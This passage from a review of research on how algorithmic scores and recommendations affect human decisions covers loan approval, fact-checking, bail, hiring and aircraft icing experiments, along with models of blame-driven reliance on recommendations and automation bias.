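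The AI was a model trained on about 300,000 Home Credit applicants. It had every detail that the specialists saw and many that they did not, and the instructions told them that it had used the application. After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. One condition had no AI, and in another the screen showed the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. In the other three, the screen showed only a "Yes" or "No" for whether that estimate was above a cut-off, which was 30%, 50% or 70%. Specialists were penalised equally for wrong approvals and wrong denials, so 50% was the best cut-off under the theory.

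| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |
| *Benchmark: approve everyone* | *66%* |
| *Benchmark: follow the AI's score* | *82%* |

The yes-or-no signal with a 50% cutoff did 4 percentage points better than the full probability and 6 points better than no AI. Specialists took about 43 seconds per application with the signal, roughly 3 seconds (7%) less than with the probability. The signal's lead over the full probability is less certain than its lead over no AI. The 4-point lead has a standard error of 1.7 points and shrinks to 2.9 points when the comparison holds the applications constant. The full probability did not differ significantly from no AI.

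Only the signal with the 50% cut-off improved decisions. All three signals were equally simple, so simplicity alone can't explain the gain. An applicant with a score of 60% should get the loan, but under the 70% cut-off the screen shows "No". The specialists understood that the messages differed in strength, but this didn't tell them what to do after a weak "No". After both "Yes" and "No", they approved more applicants under the 70% cut-off than under the 30% cut-off.

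Dreyfuss and Hoong also found that the errors came from the specialists' estimates of how likely applicants were to repay. Given those estimates, most specialists decided as their pay encouraged them to, approving when they thought repayment was more than 50% likely and denying otherwise. When they saw the full score, they gave a lot of weight to their own reading of the application, although it added nothing to the AI's. With the 50% signal, they followed the AI as long as their own estimate was between roughly 40% and 90%. Most of the gain from the signal came from good applicants whom they would otherwise have denied, especially when their own estimate was in the uncertain middle range.

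Even so, the best condition left them 8 points below what they would have achieved by always following the AI. Showing the signal instead of the full probability closed about a third of that gap. A lender that could let the AI decide would do better, so the result is useful mainly where law or liability keeps a person in charge, as it does for American mortgages.

### Who gained from the signal

The gains varied widely between people. Men gained 9.5 points from the 50% signal and women gained 2.6, although the two groups were equally accurate without AI. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind the others and made up about half of that with the AI. People who thought they knew little that the AI didn't were right in this trial, and they gained 7.4 points, against 4.2 for those who thought they knew more. Most of these comparisons had about 75 people on each side, so the exact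 sizes of the differences are uncertain.

People didn't always choose the display that had worked best for them. At the end, 69 of the 149 chose the full probability for further decisions, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. Half of those who had earned the most with a yes-or-no signal chose the probability. When asked for their ideal cut-off, many named one above 50%, although the 70% cut-off had done worst. Dreyfuss and Hoong suspect this is because lenders train their staff to pick out the clearly good applicants.

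These differences suggest giving each specialist their own cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted a statistical model to each person's past decisions and used it to predict which signal would serve them best. The model kept 55% of the specialists on the 50% cut-off, assigned 30% a 70% cut-off and 15% a 30% cut-off, and predicted that accuracy would rise by another 2.5 points. This prediction comes from the same data they used to fit the model. To test it, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a trial with 200 to 300 specialists, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, but had posted no results when they last updated the entry in May 2025.

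### Measuring how people use a score

Dreyfuss and Hoong started from a theory about biased readers, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky don't model the bias. They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x. If a designer knows V for every score and how often each score occurs, she can calculate the accuracy of any display without knowing why people respond as they do.

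The calculation depends on the shape of V. Among the fact-checkers, people who saw a score of 24% classified 73% of statements correctly, and people who saw 81% got 79% right. If the two scores are equally common, showing them gives an average accuracy of 76%. If they are merged into one message, the average score is 52.5%, and at that score people got only about 63% right. Merging lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points because V at the average score is well below the average of V at the two scores. A curve with this property everywhere is *convex*, and with a convex V, showing the full score is at least as good as showing any coarser version.

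With a different curve, merging scores can be better. Suppose people got 62% right at a score of 50% and 75% right at 70%, but only 72% right at 90%, perhaps because they stop checking when the AI is confident. Showing 50% and 90% separately gives 67% accuracy on average, while showing 70% for both gives 75%. Whether to show the full score therefore depends on the shape of one curve, which can be measured.

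The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average score behind a message, not on its wording. A message of "70%" must work the same whether every case scored 70% or half scored 50% and half 90%. The assumption allows for overconfidence, AI neglect and changes in effort, but it generally fails when human and AI evidence overlap. In an extreme case, the human knows exactly what the AI knows. Merging scores of 0% and 100% into a 50% message then does no harm, because she can already tell which score applies. If every case scored 50%, the average is the same but she has no evidence either way.

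### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran their experiment on Prolific with participants chosen to resemble American adults. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims drawn from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. About 65% of the 41,969 statements they used were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its scores. Participants could search the web, and each statement had a link to a Google search on its subject. They earned 35 cents for every correct classification, and giving accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

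In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the full score. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. When its score was 50%, people got 62% right, compared with 50% for the AI, but when its score was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI because they under-responded to the score. The estimated V was close to convex, and a formal test did not reject convexity.

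The second stage, in September 2024, tested the calculation. About 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Two of the policies let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, so they serve as benchmarks for designs in which people decide every case.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, no score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
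| People decide, full score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide, three values | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without a score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the full score | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The full score added about 3.5 points to what people achieved alone. The three-value version, which the researchers call Stoplight, did just as well, and its 0.2-point lead is well within chance. It split the scores at 40% and 68%, and participants saw the average score in each group (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than a colour. Three values were enough because the estimated V is close to three straight lines joined together. On a straight line, accuracy at the average score equals the average accuracy, so merging the scores along it loses no accuracy.

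The largest prediction error was for people without any score, who did 1.6 points better than the first stage implied. This was probably because statements that were easy for the AI were easy for people too, which slightly violates the assumption behind V. The predictions were still good, given that the researchers made them before showing anyone the displays.

To find out why people under-responded, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared participants who saw the score with those who did not and estimated how each person's own evidence affected the final answer. Overconfidence was the main cause. Of the statements that first-stage participants called certainly false, 29% were true. Removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and removing AI neglect by only 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not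 preregister the analysis. They suggest that professionals such as radiologists know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky kept the measured V but replaced GPT-4o's scores on 5,000 of the statements with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. Sol alone got 86.4% right, and people who saw its full score would get an estimated 83.0%. On the same statements, people who saw GPT-4o's score had been slightly ahead of GPT-4o alone, at 74.1% against 73.3%. With Sol, the best design would give people only 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and would beat Sol alone by 0.4 percentage points.

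No participant saw Sol's scores, so this estimate assumes that people would treat a 95% from a much better model as they treated a 95% from GPT-4o. If people come to trust better models more, V would rise at the extremes and the loss from keeping people in charge would be smaller. Sol's true accuracy is also probably higher than 86.4%, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

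### Why the two trials disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to. Well-placed categories did no harm in either trial, and the results differ only on the full score. Loan specialists gained 2 of the 14 points that separated them from the AI, while fact-checkers gained about 3.5 of 4.4, so a display that makes people follow the AI more could have helped the specialists far more.

The obvious explanation is that the fact-checkers had private information and the specialists did not. Whenever a specialist chose the answer the AI rated below 50%, the expected number of correct decisions fell, so a signal that discouraged such choices was bound to help. The fact-checkers could look things up, and their unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's scores (between 0.13 and 0.20) within the true statements and within the false ones. Discouraging them from using what they found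 would have lost some of the benefit of that information.

One calculation by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky supports this explanation. They asked which display would be best if the goal were to make people follow the AI, whether or not it was right. With the same participants and data, the best display changed from the full score to a yes-or-no signal like Dreyfuss and Hoong's. For the loan specialists, following the AI and being right were the same goal. So the best display could differ between the fact-checkers and the specialists even if both groups had the same biases.

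Private information can't fully explain these results, however. For more than half of the fact-checking statements, the AI's confidence was so high that participants would have done better to copy its score. This put them in much the same position as the loan specialists, but merging the scores still didn't noticeably raise their accuracy on those statements. The radiologists had contextual information that improved their diagnoses, yet full predictions didn't help them on average, so having private information does not ensure that people make good use of a score.

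The wording may also have contributed to the specialists' gain. A specialist who has to approve or deny a loan and reads "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" could easily take the "Yes" as advice to approve. The fact-checkers saw a plain number in every condition, because the researchers wanted to keep wording out of the experiment. The word "Yes" can't have produced the specialists' gain by itself, since it also appeared with the cut-offs at 30% and 70%, which did no better than no AI. It could still have made the signal more helpful at 50% and less helpful at the other cut-offs. Showing specialists the average score for applicants above or below 50%, instead of a yes or no, would separate the effect of merging scores from the effect of the word.

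The loan trial did not test a display with three categories, which might have kept some of the influence of a 95% score while still helping with borderline applicants. The fact-checking trial did not test a yes-or-no signal. Under the estimated V, the accuracy of such a signal would fall between the 67.3% for no score and the 73.2% for three values, because with a convex V, adding a category never lowers accuracy. That range is too wide to show whether a signal cut at 50% would have matched the full score.

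The trials also differed in their participants and AIs. The loan specialists were experienced professionals, while the fact-checkers were paid members of the public. The loan model was 14 points better than the specialists, whereas GPT-4o was only 4 points better than the fact-checkers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results. Dreyfuss and Hoong have announced experiments in which the humans learn something that the AI does not, such as the content of an interview. If private information explains why the two trials' results differ, the signal cut at 50% should lose some or all of its lead over the full probability once loan specialists have information from an interview.

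## Recommendations that are costly to reject

In the models so far, a recommendation influences a judge only by telling her something about the defendant. It can also change how much a mistake hurts her. Suppose she releases a man who then robs a shop. The robbery does the same harm whatever the software recommended, but if it recommended detention, reporters and political opponents can point out that she overruled it. To avoid that, she may detain people she believes to be low-risk. *Recommendation dependence* is this added personal harm from being wrong after rejecting a recommendation.

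### Where the added cost comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional and psychological reasons why rejecting a recommendation is costly. Institutions often investigate bad outcomes, and someone who rejected a recommendation has more to explain. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she departed from an algorithm that her colleagues follow. A manager who hires a poor worker can defend the decision more easily if the pre-employment test was positive. Reviewers are supposed to assess a judge's reasoning and ignore what the defendants did later, but they often know what happened, and this may influence them.

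These penalties fall mostly on mistakes of too little caution. An insurer may complain about an unnecessary test, but a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit. Needless detentions and rejections of good applicants rarely come to light. The added penalty for rejecting a recommendation therefore arises mainly when the recommendation was cautious and the outcome is bad.

The psychological source works even when nobody is watching. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action sets the reference point, so a judge who follows "detain" feels neither gain nor loss. If she releases the defendant instead and he behaves, she gains c_I, the cost of the needless detention she avoided. If he does harm, she loses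 c_II, but it feels like λ × c_II, where λ is above 1. She therefore chooses as if overruling "detain" added (λ − 1) × c_II to the cost of a harmful release, which doubles that cost if she feels losses twice as strongly as gains.

### How the cost shifts the cut-off

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that society's loss from each mistake stays the same, at c_I for a needless detention and c_II for a harmful release. The judge's own loss depends on the recommendation as well:

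| Mistake | After "release" | After "detain" |
|---|---|---|
| Needless detention | c_I + Δ_I | c_I |
| Harmful release | c_II | c_II + Δ_II |

Δ_I and Δ_II are the added costs, and either can be zero. After "detain", releasing a defendant whose risk is p has an expected cost to her of p × (c_II + Δ_II), and detaining him costs (1 − p) × c_I. She releases when

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

After "release", the same steps give

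p ≤ (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).

Without added costs, both cut-offs equal the usual one. If a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, that is a 25% risk. An added cost twice that of a needless detention lowers the cut-off to 17% after a "detain" recommendation and raises it to 50% after a "release" recommendation. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20%, having already allowed for the algorithm's opinion, would release him under the usual cut-off but detain him after a "detain" recommendation.

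A penalty for wrongly rejecting a recommendation doesn't deter a decision-maker who is certain that the recommendation is wrong, but she can still be deterred if every rejection is penalized, as when a hospital makes doctors fill in a form each time they depart from the software. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this second kind of penalty moves the cut-offs in the same direction as the first, but it can also lead people to follow a recommendation that they know is wrong.

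### The two-signal example with an added cost

In the earlier example, the judge's signal H and the algorithm's signal M are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A release does harm whenever H + M is at least 1, and each mistake causes a loss of 1. The algorithm recommends detention when M is above 1/2. A judge who faces no penalty for rejecting a recommendation then releases a defendant despite a recommendation to detain if H is at most 1/4, and her expected loss is 0.125.

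Now suppose a harmful release adds 2 to her loss if the recommendation was "detain", and her other losses stay the same. Her cut-off after "detain" falls from a risk of 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1 + 2) = 1/4. The risk after "detain" is 2H, so she releases only when H is at most 1/8. She now detains defendants with H between 1/8 and 1/4, whom she used to release, although their risk is between 25% and 50% and most of them would have caused no harm. The expected loss to society rises from 0.125 to 0.141. That is still well below the 0.25 expected with no algorithm, so the recommendation is still worth having in this case.

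The designer can respond by recommending detention less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, under some regularity conditions, this is the right response in general when the added cost is small. Here, the best cut-off on M moves from 1/2 to 5/9, and the loss falls only to 0.139.

### Staying silent in the middle

Letting the algorithm withhold its recommendation in uncertain cases helps more. Suppose it recommends release when M is in the lowest third, detention when M is in the highest third, and nothing in between. After "detain", the risk is now 3H, so with the added cost she releases only when H is at most 1/12. When there is no recommendation to reject, she releases if H is at most 1/2, as she would on her own. The expected loss drops to about 0.090.

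Most of that gain comes from information, since three possible messages, counting silence, reveal more about M than two do. Even a judge with no added cost would see her loss fall by 0.042, from 0.125 to 0.083. The judge with the added cost gains 0.050, and the extra comes from applying the penalty to a third of defendants instead of half. McLaughlin and Spiess show that with the added cost, the best design moves both limits up a little, which makes "detain" rarer still and, in this example, brings the loss to 0.089. They also point to Shashikumar and colleagues, who trained an algorithm that predicts sepsis to return "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

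Letting the algorithm stay silent also guarantees that, if people lose nothing extra by deciding without a recommendation, some rule does at least as well as the better of the human alone and the algorithm alone. An algorithm that never makes a recommendation leaves the human's decisions unchanged. An algorithm that always recommends its own best choice does at least as well as it would alone, because the extra loss attached to rejecting a recommendation makes people stricter about overruling it. They overrule it only when their evidence would have justified doing so anyway, so overruling never raises the expected loss. The guarantee assumes that people read the recommendations correctly, which the loan specialists and fact-checkers of the last section often failed to do with scores.

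A designer who must always recommend something has no such guarantee. Suppose half of all defendants would do harm, the judge alone is right 90% of the time, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each mistake costs 1, plus an added cost of 20 if the judge made it by rejecting the recommendation. After "detain", she releases only if the risk is below 4.5%, but even when she and the algorithm both think a defendant harmless, the risk is about 7%. After "release", she detains only if the risk is above 95%, but it is at most about 93%. She therefore follows every recommendation, and the court's error rate rises from 10% to at least 40%, whatever rule the designer picks. This result requires a large added cost and a weak algorithm. If the algorithm recommended its own best guess, an added cost below 5 would not change any of her decisions.

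### Scores can carry the same cost

Showing the full score may not remove the problem, because people may read a high score as a recommendation to detain. In a second example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the probability of harm is (H + M)/2, so nobody can be certain of the outcome. The algorithm's score runs from 25% to 75%, and both mistakes again carry a loss of 1. A judge who sees the score should release when H + M is at most 1. Suppose she treats any score above 50% as "detain" and faces an added loss of 2 if she rejects it and harm follows. Her cut-off for those defendants is then 25%, but their risk is always higher, so she detains all of them and ignores her own evidence.

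| What the judge sees | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No score | 0.375 |
| Full score, no added cost | 0.333 |
| Full score, added cost of 2 | 0.354 |
| Score withheld between 40% and 60%, added cost of 2 | 0.341 |

The added cost halves the score's value. Hiding the scores near 50% recovers about two thirds of the loss, because the judge goes back to using her own evidence for these defendants, whom the algorithm can barely tell apart. For a judge without the added cost, hiding these scores could only do harm, though the harm here would be small, at 0.003.

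McLaughlin and Spiess also conclude that if the judge already has the full score, the designer should not add an explicit recommendation, because it would give her no new information and could only distort her choice. That advice depends on her reading the score correctly and agreeing with the designer about how bad each mistake is, and Kentucky's judges and legislature disagreed about that.

### A natural experiment in Kentucky

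A Kentucky law of June 2011 comes close to testing whether recommendations do more than inform people. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level, and the law added a recommendation of release without money bail for scores below 14 points and no recommendation for scores of 14 or above. Albright argues that if a recommendation works only by conveying the risk level, adding one should have changed nothing. If it makes lenient mistakes less damaging to the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common below 14 points and stayed as common at 14 or above.

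Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the points table did not change. The court data recorded only the risk levels, so Albright reconstructed each defendant's points from the underlying answers. The same law required police to issue citations for many minor offences that had previously led to arrest. This could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright dropped the affected offences.

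The simplest comparison is between the change in lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the group with the recommendation, and the change for high-risk defendants. The rate for the first group rose by 15 percentage points relative to the second, from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the law, although the data include less than three months from that period.

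Defendants with 13 points differ little from those with 14, so Albright also compared decisions on either side of that border. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below it. Part of this gap has other causes, because defendants at 14 points are also labeled "high" and are more likely to have a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with 14 points got a lenient decision, this is an increase of about 40%.

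One problem remained. Before the law, officers could choose whether to mention the risk level, and afterwards they had to. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright measured this at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not:

| Border | What differs across it | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
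|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 points | label | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 13 and 14 points | label, past felonies and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 |

If the label had the same effect on every judge who heard it, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 implies that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. The other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 percentage points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, which is the 30 to 40% increase for borderline defendants reported in the opening section. The estimate fell from 50% for all low- and moderate-risk cases to 40% for borderline defendants, and then to 30 to 40% after the correction. This range reflects uncertainty about how much the label itself affects decisions at the border between 13 and 14 points, but not sampling error, which is considerable for the short period before the law.

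As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can see without a label that these defendants are low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Did the recommendation reduce blame?

The evidence that blame explains the increase is indirect. Albright assumes that judges worry only about blame, which a judge can share with the legislature when she follows an official recommendation to release. Suppose she gives a harmful release a weight of 3 and a needless detention a weight of 1. If sharing the blame halved the first weight to 1.5, her cut-off would rise from 25% to 40%. McLaughlin and Spiess would get the same cut-off by adding 1 to the weight of a needless detention after a rejected "release". Since few people learn of needless detentions, relief from blame more plausibly explains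 the effect of a lenient recommendation.

Albright supports the idea with anecdotes. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after his office set low bail for a man who went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the amount did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that flags patients as high-risk, wondered how anyone could let a flagged patient go.

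Other explanations fit the numbers too. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to decide, whether or not anyone would blame them. They may also have learned from the recommendation, but not from the label alone, that the state regarded "moderate" as an acceptable risk. The result for people with no risk factors counts against this second explanation, since judges had little to learn about their risk, but it doesn't rule out deference. In the April 2025 paper, Albright concludes only that the results are consistent with reduced liability for judges. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website is equally cautious but less specific, referring to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

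Albright cites two other studies in which official recommendations changed decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when officials miscalculated a sentencing guideline, the mistaken recommendation affected the sentence. Hausman found that US immigration officers released about half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

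### Judges who overrule the algorithm

If people follow recommendations more because rejecting them is costly, some good overrides disappear. How much this matters depends on how good the overrides are. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' overrides in 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020, heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The software there recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges rejected 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

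Judges may disagree with the software because they want to release more or fewer people, or because they think it has ranked defendants wrongly. To isolate the ranking, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so they had to estimate it. The court assigns judges almost at random, so they plotted the judges' release rates against the rates at which the released defendants missed court or committed new crimes, and extended the line to a judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for defendants below various scores.

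At the same release rates, the defendants judges released caused trouble 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the others did, so you can't tell who is good at overruling it from how often they do it. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant's violent arrest.

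These judges had usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. They had little chance to learn anything from the defendant in person. A judge or doctor who spends an hour with someone might make better decisions when overruling the software.

### Whether more adherence would help

A cost that discourages overrides this poor seems beneficial, and the two-signal example shows when it would be. We can compare the judge in that example with a colleague who makes decisions in the same way but whose signal H, unknown to him, is unrelated to the outcome.

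| Design | Judge with good evidence | Judge with worthless evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two recommendations, no added cost | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Two recommendations, added cost of 2 | 0.141 | 0.344 |
| Silent in the middle third, added cost of 2 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| Always follows the algorithm | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The added cost lowers the second judge's loss by twice as much as it raises the first judge's. If more than a third of a court's judges were like the second, the cost would improve the court's decisions on average. Given the share of weak judges that Angelova and colleagues found, their city was probably past that point, and following every recommendation would have helped it. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and the judges released 83%. But an estimated 13.8% of the people the algorithm would have released would have missed court or committed a new crime,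 compared with 15.9% of those the judges released.

Fear of blame discourages only one kind of override, so it would not produce that result. Judges in this city released about 9% of all defendants against a recommendation to detain, and detained about 10% against a recommendation to release. A judge who worries about headlines will release fewer people against a recommendation to detain, but has no reason to detain fewer against a recommendation to release, so she detains more people overall.

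Elections seem to have this effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The recommendations carried the same information throughout, so the change must come from the consequences of a mistake for the judge. But an election makes every harmful release worse for the judge, whether or not it contradicts a recommendation. Judges jailed more people as a result, with little change in the rate at which defendants missed court or committed new crimes.

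In contrast, Kentucky's lenient recommendation encouraged judges to release people they would otherwise have held. Fear of blame does not deter judges from overriding a recommendation like this. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that recommendation dependence can improve decisions when the decision maker and the designer disagree about how bad each mistake is, and Albright makes a similar point about judges and society. A higher release rate does not show whether Kentucky's judges were too strict to begin with, because that is a question about values.

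A court could instead require judges with weak records to justify their overrides and let the best judges override freely. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated gap with the algorithm was one percentage point larger in the earlier half had, on average, a gap 0.69 points larger in the later half. But the estimates for individual judges are noisy, and of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, only a background in law enforcement predicted weak performance.

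Removing all liability from people could create a different problem, because the company that provides the advice may then bear more of the loss. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider and a decision maker who share the cost of errors, where the decision maker can pay to review a case more closely. The provider does best by designing its advice around whether she will review the case, and may give the same advice for cases that call for opposite actions. The pair can then do worse than the better of the two would alone, even though nobody in the model is biased. Moving liability towards the decision maker reduces the distortion. This doesn't contradict McLaughlin and Spiess, who object to the extra penalty for mistakes made after rejecting advice, not to liability for mistakes in general.

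### Recommending only where people go wrong

A designer who expects people to follow recommendations selectively can aim the recommendations at cases where people need help. The hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, mentioned earlier, tested this on 1,083 people. Each participant saw the job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, A to E. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Either piece of information, used perfectly on its own, gives the right answer for 76% of applicants.

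| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 69.5% |
| Best decision on its own | don't hire | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% |
| Same, but silent on B and C | don't hire | silent | hire | hire | 78.8% |
| Ignores engineers | don't hire | hire | hire | don't hire | 81.6% |
| Ignores engineers, silent on B and C | don't hire | silent | hire | don't hire | 80.1% |

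The algorithm that ignores engineers and the algorithm that would decide best on its own give different recommendations only for type E applicants. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but fewer than half of those who wanted sales or communications jobs were, so the algorithm that ignores engineers recommends "don't hire." Participants knew that engineers were good and generally overruled this recommendation for them. They rejected this algorithm's recommendations more often than those of the algorithm that decides best alone (26% against 20%) and still got more decisions right. A manager who chose the algorithm that staff followed more often would therefore have chosen the one that led to fewer correct decisions.

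The evidence on withholding recommendations is mixed. Leaving them out for types B and C improved the algorithm that decides best alone by 2.6 percentage points, but it did not help the algorithm that ignores engineers, where the 1.5-point drop is within chance. A perfect reasoner would have done best with the last algorithm in the table, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants made noisy choices without a recommendation, so withholding one left some decisions to people who were not good at them. The experiment also left out the institutional reason for withholding recommendations, because participants had no blame to avoid. After a mistake, they had the same chance at the $2 bonus whether they had followed or defied the algorithm.

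The participants had unusually good conditions for judging the advice. Each screen showed how personality and job related to quality, and which recommendation the algorithm gave for each type. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The better designs had a larger advantage among those who answered correctly, and the results for the others were too noisy to conclude much from.

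McLaughlin and Spiess knew everything about the applicants in the experiment. In the November 2026 version of the paper, they propose a rule for designers who have only records of past decisions and know which ones turned out to be wrong. For each type of case, the designer looks at the decisions managers made without help. The algorithm recommends hiring if enough of the people they turned down were good that hiring them all would have been better. It recommends against hiring if enough of the people they hired were bad that hiring none of them would have been better. Otherwise, it makes no recommendation. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for each recommendation is half.

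The rule can't lower average performance as long as people are at least as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one and decide no worse when the algorithm gives no recommendation, but this safety makes it cautious. In the experiment, 43% of the type A applicants that unaided participants hired were bad. Because that is less than half, the rule would make no recommendation on type A, where all four tested algorithms recommended against hiring. It would recommend hiring type E, because 53% of the type E applicants whom unaided participants turned down were good. The best algorithm in the experiment recommended against hiring type E, since participants could be expected to ignore that advice for engineers. If the designer assumes that people change their wrong decisions much more often than their right ones, the rule makes more recommendations and eventually recommends against type E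 as well. The designer can't check that assumption from records of unaided decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest testing it by randomly assigning cases to different recommendation rules and keeping, for each type, the recommendation that led to the best outcomes.

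## What happens when the algorithm is wrong

Participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment could overrule bad advice about engineers because they knew that every engineer was good. A wrong recommendation is more dangerous when people have no such knowledge, or have it but don't stop to use it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the two kinds of error it leads to. A nurse makes an error of commission by giving a drug because the software wrongly recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a patient's decline because no alarm went off.

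The choice between information and recommendations matters most for errors of commission. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly concludes that a patient has a bacterial infection. If the screen shows "bacterial infection likely", the doctor still has to choose a treatment. While she does so, she may remember that the patient has no fever and begin to doubt the diagnosis. If the screen shows "start antibiotics", she can prescribe them without considering what is wrong with the patient. To check the advice, she would have to work out which illness would justify antibiotics and then compare it with what she knows about the patient.

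A description can be wrong without affecting the decision. If the cut-off for acting is 25%, a risk score of 40% leads to the same action as the correct score of 30%, whereas a wrong recommendation is always for the wrong action. A fair comparison of the two designs therefore has to base both displays on the same mistaken diagnosis.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Aviation researchers made such a comparison more than 20 years ago. Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tail stall, which means it suddenly loses lift. The standard response is to lower the nose if the wing is stalling and raise it if the tail is. Pilots can easily mistake one problem for the other, because they often can't see the tail from the cockpit. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that in a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said they detected ice mainly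 by looking for it.

Sarter and Schroeder put 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time.

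Both displays helped when they were accurate and left pilots worse off than no aid when they were not. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates by the accuracy of the aid, without separating the two displays:

| Aid | Approaches that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Inaccurate command displays did more harm than inaccurate status displays. Inaccurate displays were also especially harmful when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. That fits the idea that people catch a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with other evidence, since a pilot who doesn't know how tail ice feels has little to compare it with. It would also explain why the status display could do harm, because a pilot who wrongly believes that the tail is iced will choose the wrong response on his own.

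Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In a later summary, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, were more favourable to command displays. They suggested that a command display may be preferable when the pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. They favoured the status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, too few to establish how much time a pilot needs before a status display becomes the better choice.

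### Gains in routine work, losses in failures

Other human factors experiments point the same way. In a 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury, people identified aircraft with the help of status information, a recommendation, or both. All three kinds of aid improved performance when they were accurate. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least among people who saw only status information.

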